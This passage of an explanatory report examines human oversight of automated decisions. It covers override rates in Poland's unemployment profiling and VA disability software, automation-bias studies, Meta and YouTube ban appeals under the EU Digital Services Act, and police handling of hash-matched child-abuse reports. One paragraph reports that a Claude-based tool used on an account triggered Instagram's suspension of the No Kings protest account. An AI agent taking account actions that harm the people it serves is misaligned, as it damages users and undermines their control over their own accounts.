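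The count also leaves out some of the clerks' influence. Clerks chose which preset answer matched what a person had said, and 61 percent of those surveyed reported that, in at least half of their interviews, they heard replies that fit none of the options. A clerk could influence the score through this choice without recording an override. HIIG reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, while others treated the computer as the final decision-maker.

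Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research focused too much on people's tendency to trust computers. The Polish evidence suggests that policy, the organization, professional factors and the technology also affect whether clerks overrule the system. Training clerks to be more skeptical would not be enough, because it would not give them more time or protect them from their supervisors.

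### How the ministry used the figure, and how profiling ended

Designers of a scoring tool would normally test whether it measures what they say it measures, for example by checking whether people it places far from the labor market take longer to find work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the ministry had done no proper test of this kind. It relied partly on the absence of mass protest by job center staff and on the 0.58 percent override rate.

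The ministry acknowledged in its own documents that clerks avoided making corrections, which undermined the argument. It tried to encourage more corrections, partly by adding a list of standard reasons for clerks to pick from. It also considered reprogramming the tool to predict where clerks would object. That would have made the tool's results match the clerks' decisions more often, but if clerks were objecting to only some of its mistakes, the change could have corrected only those.

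Other institutions found faults that the override rate had not revealed. A digital rights foundation won access to the scoring rules in court in 2016. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, because it scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have specified the personal data the tool could use. The ruling was based on that procedural point and did not establish how many profiles were wrong. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

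### What an override rate can prove

An override rate does set a limit on how much good the reviewers can have done, because they cannot correct more mistakes than the number of results they change. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and reviewers change 60 of them, or 0.6 percent. If the software got E decisions wrong, and E is at least 60, the number still wrong after review lies between

E − 60 and E + 60

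The lower figure applies if every override fixed a mistake, and the upper figure applies if every override replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review, if every override was right | Wrong after review, if every override was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (0.6%) | 0 | 120 |
| 500 (5%) | 440 | 560 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,940 | 2,060 |

If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, at least 88 percent of its mistakes survive review, however skilled the reviewers are. If it is wrong in 0.6 percent, the same reviewers could have corrected every mistake or doubled the number. To tell these cases apart, an agency needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from a sampling audit.

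The perfect result is possible but not very likely. If only 0.6 percent of results are wrong, a reviewer sees a mistake about once in 167 cases. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to engage when they should. They trace the idea to a 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which observed that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Reviewers may therefore be least attentive when a tool is very accurate.

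A high override rate is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the software is poor, or that reviewers distrust it and change good results. It is at least evidence that reviewers feel able to disagree, as the physicians reviewing Medicare requests in Texas may have.

Variation in how often reviewers change results can be more informative than the average rate, if the agency also knows their caseloads. More than half of Polish clerks changed nothing in the first six months, which could reflect chance or widespread rubber-stamping, depending on how many people each clerk profiled. If every clerk had profiled 113 people and had the same 0.58 percent chance of changing each result, about half would have made no changes by chance. With 500 people each, only about one clerk in 20 would have made none, and the ministry would have had good reason to ask why more than half did.

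Even an audit of Poland's profiling would have needed a standard for the right answer, and the ministry had never shown that its profiles measured anything. Two careful auditors might have disagreed about whether someone belonged in profile II or III. Error rates make more sense for a question such as whether an unemployment claimant earned wages in a particular week.

### When overruling the software is the mistake

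Reviewers do sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones, as in the table's last column. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026), from the inspector general who investigated the Philadelphia authorizer, examined what happened when VA staff overruled the software they use to rate disabilities. This software, which is also rules-based, suggests ratings and payment dates and warns staff when a decision appears to break a rule.

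Staff overrode it about 50,800 times from April through September 2024. The inspectors checked a random sample of 244 overrides, divided among five types.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Sampled | Estimated share unwarranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a repeat medical exam is not allowed | 660 | 137 | 73% |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 18% |
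| Prompt to consider extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | None found |
| Suggested disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | None found |
| Suggested start date for payments | 160 | 12 | None found |

Altogether, about 5,200 overrides, or roughly one in ten, were unwarranted. In another 4,700 cases, staff were right to overrule the software but gave a reason that did not explain why.

The inspectors found 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample. Twelve of them had led to avoidable spending, totaling about $67,200 in the sampled cases alone, and most of the others could still affect a payment or lead to an unnecessary exam later. One override gave a veteran two ratings for the same foot pain, under flat feet and under plantar fasciitis, and led to an overpayment of about $3,700. Another kept a veteran on a temporary 100 percent rating when the regulations called for a reduction to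 10 percent, which cost about $16,000 in benefits and $490 for an unnecessary exam.

The results for suggested ratings are less reassuring given VBA's own evaluation in fiscal year 2025, which found only about 64 percent of these overrides accurate. If that rate applied to the overrides the inspectors sampled, the chance of finding 24 good ones in a row would be less than one in 10,000. The two teams must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. An agency needs to define a correct override before it can measure whether its reviewers are right to disagree with the software.

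The review also covered only cases in which staff disagreed with the software, so it does not show how often they failed to disagree when they should have. The tool that suggests payment dates is a likely place to find such failures. The inspector general had reported in 2025 that this tool produced inaccurate dates, yet staff overrode it only about 160 times in six months, and all 12 of the overrides sampled were justified. Staff do not have to use the tool, so the low number may partly reflect how rarely they rely on it, but it may also mean that many wrong dates were not corrected.

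VBA's local quality teams took on routine checks of overrides in January 2018. VBA dropped the procedure in February 2019 after finding that most overrides were correct and that staff had already reversed some of the listed ones before finishing the decision. By the time of the review, one regional office had more than 15,000 unchecked overrides waiting, and some employees did not know that the screen for checking them existed. VA OIG recommended bringing back the checks with individual feedback. VBA agreed, and also plans to have a new dashboard for tracking overrides by the end of December 2026.

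### The cost of disagreeing

Both the Polish and the VA systems required reviewers to justify overruling the software. A Polish clerk could accept a profile without explanation, which gives a busy reviewer an incentive to agree. If an office has 2.2 minutes for each decision, a justification that takes four minutes to write uses up the time for almost two other cases.

The written reason also exposes the reviewer to blame, because a supervisor can find the signed explanation for changing a good result, while a reviewer who accepts a bad one can say that the computer suggested it. Polish clerks' fear of repercussions was therefore reasonable, even if supervisors seldom acted.

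There are still good arguments for requiring a reason for overrides. The VA's unwarranted overrides show that an agency needs a way to find out why staff disagree with the software, and a sound explanation can help the agency fix it. VBA got little of this benefit because it had never published guidance on what a valid justification should contain. All 31 employees who discussed the subject with the inspectors agreed that guidance would help.

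Requiring a written explanation may also discourage careless overrides. VA staff only had to pick a reason from a list to override the system on a repeat exam, and 73 percent of those overrides were unwarranted. To override a suggested rating or payment date, they also had to write an explanation, and inspectors found nothing wrong with the 36 overrides they sampled. However, the housebound prompt also required only a choice from a list, and all ten of those overrides were justified. The five types differ in so many other ways that the pattern is weak evidence about the effect of writing.

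An agency could reduce the imbalance without giving up the explanations. It could ask for a short reason in a random sample of cases where the reviewer accepts the result, so that agreeing is not always quicker. Or it could have reviewers record their own view before they see the software's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. Both changes would take time that a short-staffed office may not have.

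Poland took the opposite approach and made disagreement easier by giving clerks a list of standard reasons. Overrides seem to have become more common after the first months, but the list may not have caused the change, because clerks were also gaining experience with the tool.

### What experiments and field studies found

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes human oversight as central to efforts to regulate government algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. Poland fits this criticism well, since the ministry cited its clerks' agreement to support an untested formula.

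*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is more encouraging about reviewers. It studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A model gave them a risk score for each call, but a technical fault had made some of the displayed scores wrong. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the call and with county records, which gave them grounds for doubting it. Because the study looked at working screeners rather than laboratory volunteers, it is strong evidence that experienced staff can catch a system's mistakes, though it doesn't show that they caught all of them.

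*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The researchers reported no evidence of automation bias. However, the experiments tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, so a poor reviewer who accepts bad advice equally readily from both would show no bias.

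*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence from a benefits office. It reports a randomized trial at Colorado's unemployment agency of a tool that used language models to suggest topics and draft follow-up questions for a claimant or employer. The tool did not recommend whether to pay the claim. Eight adjudicators produced 788 drafts for past claims from people who had quit their jobs, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

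All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. Editing the draft took up the time it saved. Two adjudicators did write better questionnaires with the tool, and both said it often suggested topics they would have missed.

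Adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it completely. Edits to the other drafts can't be compared directly with Polish overrides, because editing is a normal part of writing, while changing a profile meant rejecting the tool's answer. The Colorado trial also had independent reviewers judge the results, which the Polish ministry did not. The reviewers strongly preferred the drafts that adjudicators had worked on to the ones the model produced alone, so the edits were improvements on average. Magesh and colleagues took this as a sign that adjudicators were not relying on the tool too much. But they did not plant known mistakes in the drafts, so the trial does not show how many serious errors an adjudicator would have caught.

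These findings conflict less than they appear to. The hotline screeners and the Colorado adjudicators had other evidence to consider and knew what a good answer looked like. Polish clerks also had other evidence, since they met the job seeker in person, but they were judging an ill-defined category in understaffed offices.

### Who varied the workload?

None of these studies assigned reviewers different caseloads or time limits. They can show that people are able to correct software, but not how quickly that ability fades as caseloads grow. The Polish evidence on lack of time comes from accounts of how clerks worked, and a clerk with more time might still have feared the supervisor.

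The Colorado trial includes one indirect comparison of work done with and without time pressure. Quality reviewers also compared questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the trial version in 56 percent of 105 comparisons and the original in 26 percent. The trial had no backlog, so time pressure may explain some of the difference. But the agency had picked relatively experienced adjudicators, who may also have taken extra care because they knew they were being studied. Magesh and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

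An agency could test the effect of workload directly by giving reviewers files with known errors and randomly assigning each reviewer either 20 minutes or two minutes per file. If it also varied whether reviewers saw the software's answer, it could find out how many missed errors were due to haste and how many to automation bias. The files would have to resemble real ones, and reviewers would need to work long enough to get tired.

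Magesh and colleagues expect their tool to be most helpful when caseloads are high, and one of the adjudicators said the same about backlogs. That is also when adjudicators would have the least time to edit the drafts. Less editing might be tolerable in this case, since reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the agency's original questions by 54 percent to 31, though with only 90 comparisons the result is uncertain. An unnecessary question takes up some of the claimant's time, and the adjudicator still has to decide the claim. But when the software proposes the decision itself, a claimant can lose the benefit because of an unedited draft.

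## Account bans and appeals on large platforms

Meta and YouTube both say that a person decides appeals of account bans, and EU law requires human involvement in them. Many banned users doubt that a person reviewed their appeals, because the refusal arrived within minutes or never named the post that broke the rules. The best evidence of whether someone did would be the platforms' records of what their reviewers opened and for how long.

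Meta has used AI for years to detect spam and abuse, and recently began testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). These tools classify posts and accounts, and Meta doesn't describe them as AI agents. Its customer support assistant is closer to an agent, because it can reset a password or report a scam for a user.

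### From the flag to the dispute body

Violations on Instagram can add strikes to an account. Each strike lasts a year, and Meta disables the account once it has enough of them. Meta can also disable an account for one sufficiently serious post, such as child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, describes these rules in its decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

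The Oversight Board agreed with Meta's permanent ban of an account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted an image of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta's staff had examined the account's threats only because the journalist knew people at the company. Meta removed an insulting post after the journalist's first complaint, but identified the two threats only in a second review.

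The notice a banned user gets may not help much. None of the users in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* had learned which post had led to the ban. Banned users can appeal to Meta, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists the final decision on these appeals among the jobs people will keep. A companion announcement, Meta (2026), promises only that people will "play a key role".

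If the appeal fails, a user in the EU can go to a certified dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which charges users nothing. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and the centre's staff compare it with the platform's rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). The platform doesn't have to follow the centre's decision.

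| Stage of an account ban | Does anyone promise a person? | Evidence of a person's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | No | A user's complaint sometimes starts the process |
| Ban | Not for every ban | Meta's internal experts decided the bullseye case |
| Notice | No | None in the BBC's cases |
| Appeal to Meta | Yes | A moderator reportedly upheld one mistaken ban |
| Outside dispute body | Yes | Staff saw the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes |

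### How much time reviewers have

In its two announcements, Meta does not say how many appeals a reviewer handles in a shift, how long each one takes, what accuracy target reviewers must meet, or whether they see the AI's label before they judge a post.

Human reviewers may be able to handle the number of appeals. In July 2025, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over sexualized comments and imagery relating to children, the BBC reported. If a tenth of those users appealed and each case took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 10,600 hours. About 88 reviewers working six hours a day could finish it in 20 days. Those accounts are only a fraction of all bans, and the appeal rate could be higher. Still, a company of Meta's size could probably afford to have people read appeals, even though it could never have them read every post.

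Meta is cutting the workforce that reviews content. It said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, over the next few years, and that AI would take over only where it consistently outperformed existing methods. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta also laid off thousands of its own staff, including people who judged accounts and handled appeals. TikTok has been making similar cuts.

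Most workers' accounts are anonymous, such as those of the Meta employees who described "skeleton teams" to the Guardian. A lawsuit by 26 former Meta employees may produce sworn evidence, but it concerns whether an algorithm chose them for layoffs. Meta says people made those choices. Neither source establishes how many seconds a moderator gets for each post.

The cuts could also make the AI harder to check. Before a new system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's answers with those of its most experienced reviewers. This comparison will remain useful only if Meta keeps enough of those reviewers and gives them enough time per case.

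### The mistaken bans at Meta

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often over alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

One of the banned users was a former teacher from London, whom the BBC called Ryan. Instagram banned Ryan in May for child sexual exploitation. Ryan spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Instagram banned Ryan again.

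If the BBC's information is right, Meta kept its promise of a human reviewer in Ryan's case and still reached the wrong answer. The moderator may have rushed, deferred to the software or simply misjudged the account. A rule that only requires a person to take part would not have helped Ryan.

Other users got their accounts back after journalists contacted Meta. Instagram restored a 21-year-old Texan's account about seven hours after the BBC raised it with Meta's press office, and a Dutch dress shop's account the same week the BBC asked about it. These reversals are good evidence that the first decisions were wrong, or at least that Meta could not defend them. But journalists choose the most convincing cases, so it is hard to infer from them how common mistakes are.

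The complaints continued in 2026. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal to nearly a million followers, lost both accounts in March over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and refused any further review. The Next Web, summarizing a New York Times investigation, says Meta had announced that AI would handle such appeals. But in its own posts from March, Meta said people would make the final decision. The week's wait doesn't show whether a person or AI decided Hanson's appeal, since it may have spent most of that time in a queue.

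Meta told the Times that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, and that its new tools make fewer mistakes than its staff. That is a reasonable defense of the new software, but it doesn't explain why appeals failed to correct the old software's mistakes. After hackers seized the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group run by Athenia Rodney, Meta banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent Meta identity documents and wrote to its employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the Times intervened.

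AI agents may be a new cause of mistaken bans. In October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, and Meta said a tool based on Anthropic's model Claude had triggered the suspension. *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* (Dobler, 2026) reports the suspension and then advises businesses that give AI agents access to their accounts, which suggests that No Kings, not Meta, was using the tool.

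### YouTube's fast refusals

In November 2025, creators reported that YouTube had terminated their channels for "spam, deceptive practices and scams" and rejected their appeals almost at once. The animator Nani Josh, who had 650,000 subscribers, said YouTube rejected the appeal in five minutes, according to Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*. In a related dispute over videos about installing Windows 11, It's FOSS cites an Ars Technica report that YouTube rejected some appeals in under a minute. YouTube later restored the videos but denied that automation had decided the removals or the appeals.

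On November 8 YouTube told a creator who had been waiting since October 1 that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response", PPC Land reported. The company said it had manually reviewed hundreds of the cases circulating online and upheld most of the terminations, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). It told creators it had found no widespread problem, Search Engine Journal reported.

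The time between an appeal and its refusal limits how long anyone could have spent reviewing it. If Josh's account is accurate, nobody spent more than five minutes on the appeal. In that time a reviewer could recognize a channel that has uploaded the same scam video a thousand times, but could not watch much of an animator's work and check whether it is original, although they might have recognized some other sign of spam. A refusal in under a minute is hard to reconcile with a reviewer watching a tutorial and reading the appeal, unless someone had studied the video before removing it.

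Some creators also found signs that YouTube's support messages came through Sprinklr, an automated customer service system. This is weak evidence that the decisions were automated, because software can send the message after a person has made the decision.

YouTube's later review of hundreds of cases also does not establish whether a person or a machine handled the original appeals, because it took place after the complaints had spread online. It does offer some evidence about whether the terminations were right. If YouTube judged those cases correctly, most of the creators had broken its rules, and a machine could have correctly rejected their appeals in seconds. But YouTube was reviewing its own decisions, and it has published too little about these cases for outsiders to check them.

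### Evidence that a person looked

A platform could answer many of these complaints from its own logs, much as the VA's inspectors in Philadelphia counted the documents an officer had opened. The log for a refused appeal would need to show when the reviewer opened the case, which posts or videos they displayed, how much of each video they played, whether the AI's label was already on the screen, and when they decided.

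A detailed refusal letter is weaker evidence of human review than it used to be, because a language model can write one that names the post and responds to the user's explanation. A log can't show whether a reviewer watched a video or left it running in another window, and in Ryan's case it would presumably have recorded a review by a person who still made a mistake. Auditing a sample of refused appeals would be a better test of the reviews' quality.

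In the meantime, platforms could publish simpler figures, such as the distribution of review times, particularly the share of appeals refused in less than a minute. They could also publish the share of appeals that succeed, separately for bans made by software and bans made by people. If reviewers almost never reversed the software's bans but often reversed their colleagues', the platform would need to show that the software was that much more accurate.

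### Article 20(6) and the Commission

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to let users complain about a ban or a removed post. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms cannot make those decisions solely by automated means. The rule covers only complaints, so a platform can still use software alone to impose the original ban. It can also use software to sort complaints or suggest answers.

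The article sets no minimum time for a review, and its meaning of supervision is open to argument. Read strictly, it requires someone to examine every complaint, but a platform might argue that its staff only need to oversee a system that answers thousands of them. The strict reading fits the purpose of an appeal better, because a supervisor who sees only totals cannot notice that one user's account was hacked.

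The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users could neither explain why they were appealing nor attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Even a careful reviewer would therefore have had little information beyond what the software already had. YouTube does ask users for a reason when they appeal a channel termination.

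On November 30, 2026, the Commission made promises from Meta legally binding. Within four months, Meta must add a text box to its appeals and let users attach up to three files. This should help someone like Rodney, who had identity documents but no effective way to submit them. By accepting the promises, the Commission spared Meta a possible fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue under the DSA.

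Meta's promises, as described by the Commission and the press, cover what users can send but not who will read it. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that the Commission has no open case on Meta's content moderation or complaint handling. The Commission said that closing this part of the investigation does not mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new cases.

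National regulators may address the question first. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about platforms that restricted accounts or posts without a proper reason. It has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about how platforms give reasons and handle complaints, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*.

### Results at the dispute bodies

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026 and decided about 10,300. It saw the disputed content in 2,907 of those cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59 percent of them. It decided the other 7,378 for the user by default. Including the defaults would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent, but a default shows only that the platform failed to supply the content.

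| Type of dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those | Defaults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

The 35 percent rate for suspended accounts is the least reliable of these, because Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes. Those cases could easily differ from the rest. For example, Meta might find the offending post more easily when the violation was clear. The centre says platforms sometimes claim they cannot find the post that led to a ban, or send only the user's profile text. If Meta's own reviewers also lack that post when they decide an appeal, they cannot check the ban properly.

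A default decision in the user's favour often changes nothing, and the centre gets messages every week from frustrated users who won. According to Dawn, YouTube sent no content during the centre's first reporting period, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube has since started to cooperate. The centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, so many of the people affected by the 2025 bans could not have used it.

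User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the cases it concluded in 2025. Default decisions inflate that figure. Among cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted post, it decided 66 percent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favor. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1 percent of the time. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights.

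As with Medicare appeals, none of these rates applies to all the platform's decisions, because the people who complain are not a random sample. The platforms' responses to the recommendations are easier to interpret. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok's handling of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 percent of cases, compared with around 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Both companies are subject to the same law, so the gap suggests that much depends on how willing a platform is to cooperate.

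The dispute bodies also have an interest in attracting cases. According to RTÉ, Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board and now charges platforms a fee per case. This incentive does not make its decisions wrong, but platforms might reasonably want someone else to check a sample of them.

### The case for automation

Meta's case for automation rests partly on accuracy. In early tests, its new AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent. Suppose a review team removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If the mistake rate is the share of removals that are wrong, the AI would remove about 1,875 posts, about 75 of them wrongly, so fewer legitimate posts would be lost despite almost twice as many removals. Meta ran these tests itself and has published too little about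 the method for others to repeat them.

Speed matters most to targets of abuse. The threats against the journalist stayed on Instagram until someone at Meta took a personal interest, and a good automated check could have found them much sooner. In disputes over posts that were reported as hate speech but left up, Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platforms 70 percent of the time. Disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, mostly concerned posts in Slovak that the filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages.

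Automation can also spare moderators from looking at disturbing material all day, and Meta names repetitive reviews of graphic content as work that AI should take over. But if software settles the easy cases, the remaining moderators will see fewer posts, and a larger share of those could be disturbing or hard to judge.

Consistency helps with first decisions more than with appeals. Software that applies a rule the same way every time will repeat its mistake on appeal if it has the same information. The Oversight Board objects for this reason to appeals that run a ban through the same automated process again. It sees a role for AI that considers the user's written explanation, but wants human review to take priority in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

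## Child-abuse reports that no moderator has opened

When a US platform finds suspected child sexual abuse material on an account, it must report the material and also decide whether to ban the user. Platforms often find the material with matching software and report it without anyone opening the file. The police then have to check the file themselves, and they may need a warrant to open it.

### From the platform to the police

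Federal law requires platforms to report the abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and makes the report available to police, often a regional Internet Crimes Against Children task force in the US.

Hash matching, a common detection method, uses fixed software rather than an AI agent. Judge Pan (2026) describes Google's version in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*. A trained reviewer first looks at a file and classifies it as abuse material. Software then converts the file into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and Google stores the hash. If another user uploads a file with a matching hash, the software flags it. A reviewer sometimes opens the new file before Google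 reports it, but Google sends other reports automatically.

The reporting form has a "File Viewed by Company" checkbox for each file. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people, platforms often do not indicate whether anyone viewed the file. They may lack the staff to look, or want to spare reviewers from harmful material. If the box is blank, NCMEC can't open the file, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent.

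### Why police may need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private parties. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they go no further. In a 1984 case, FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to reopen the package without a warrant because they would learn only what the employees had already discovered. In 1980, it had ruled against FBI agents who watched misdelivered films. The recipient had seen only the boxes and could not make out what was on the films.

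In *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide which of these cases an automatic match resembled. Google had reported four attachments in Luke Wilson's email without anyone opening them, and a task force agent in San Diego then viewed them without a warrant. The court ruled that the agent had gone beyond Google's search and vacated Wilson's conviction.

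Google's report had given only a general category for each image. The agent learned what the images showed by opening them, and used those details to obtain further warrants. Opening them was also a new intrusion on Wilson's privacy, since nobody at Google had seen the attachments. The government argued that a Google employee had once viewed identical images. Berzon answered that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so Wilson's privacy in his own copy was not affected when an employee viewed someone else's.

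Courts still disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that no moderator has opened. The Sixth Circuit reasoned in 2020 that if matching is reliable enough, police who open the file see only what an employee has already seen. Berzon thought reliability mattered to whether police could get a warrant, not to whether they needed one. The state had prosecuted Wilson separately, and EFF notes that a California appeals court had reached the opposite result on the same files.

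| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open a matched file that nobody has viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Reddick (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | Miller (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | Wilson (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | Maher (2024) | Yes |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | Gasper (2026) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | Lowers (March 2026) | Yes |
| Eleventh Circuit | Brillhart (July 2026) | No |
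| D.C. Circuit | Johnson (July 2026) | Left undecided |

The case note *CA11* (2026) describes the Eleventh Circuit's ruling, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) covers Gasper. The D.C. Circuit had an extra reason for caution because Google's video tool also flags slightly altered copies and videos that mix known material with other content, and Pan knew of no court that had applied the doctrine to an inexact match.

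Prosecutors can sometimes use evidence from a search that broke the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reported that the Second Circuit found a violation in *United States of America v. Ryan M. Maher* (2024) but still refused to exclude the evidence. The Fourth and D.C. Circuits also let prosecutors use their evidence. But police can't count on this. In 2025 a federal trial court in Wisconsin refused to excuse a similar search as a good-faith mistake, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment when they viewed suspected* (2025).

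### The cost of the missing look

Police can often get a warrant. Devin's Digest (2026) quotes a May 2026 appeals ruling that upheld a warrant based partly on hash matches, although officers had not viewed the files. But someone has to write an application that explains how the matching works and take it to a judge. The agent in Wilson's case testified that the San Diego task force now applies for a warrant whenever no one at the platform has viewed the images.

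Suppose that US police receive 100,000 reports a year with three unopened files each, about the average for a report. If a moderator needs ten seconds per file, the platform would save about 830 hours by not viewing them. If a detective needs two hours to obtain a warrant for each report, the police would spend 200,000 hours, the work of about 100 full-time officers. In practice, police would probably leave many of those reports unopened.

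The number of child-abuse reports that no moderator has opened is hard to establish because NCMEC's main annual report does not give the share of files that platform staff had viewed.

A record of which files a reviewer has opened helps only if police use it. In *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) describes a Google report containing 156 files, which identified the 31 that a reviewer had opened. A Virginia detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. The detective could have avoided this violation by starting with the files Google had viewed.

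The long delay in that case came from a misdirected report, not the warrant requirement. Google sent the report in September 2019, and NCMEC forwarded it to the wrong county, where the sheriff's office left it for about half a year. The detective in the right city did not open the files until May 2020.

### How many reports, and from whom

Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, of which 13.8 million came from Meta. The drop does not show that there was less abuse, because the way reports are counted also changed. NCMEC's Yiota Souras told Congress that in 2024 NCMEC began letting platforms bundle reports about a single viral post, and that only Meta was using the feature.

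Reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline rose to 21.3 million in 2025, according to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and nearly 11 million of them came from Meta. US police face fewer, since only about 2 million concerned activity traced to the US.

The REPORT Act of 2024 added to the volume by requiring platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means contacting a child online in order to abuse them. Enticement reports rose 158 percent in 2025, to 1.4 million. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. NCMEC believes the new figures give a more realistic picture of trafficking. Platforms may also have filed some of the extra reports out of caution, because the Act raised the maximum fines for deliberately failing to report, and no law specifies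 what information a report must contain.

In February 2026 a New Mexico investigator testified that many of the tips from Meta were "junk". One account can't establish how common bad tips are, but national figures also suggest a problem. The Washington Times (2026) reported that police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open an investigation. These figures don't show how useful the remaining reports were.

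Reports related to generative AI also rose sharply in 2025, though the published counts measure different things.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
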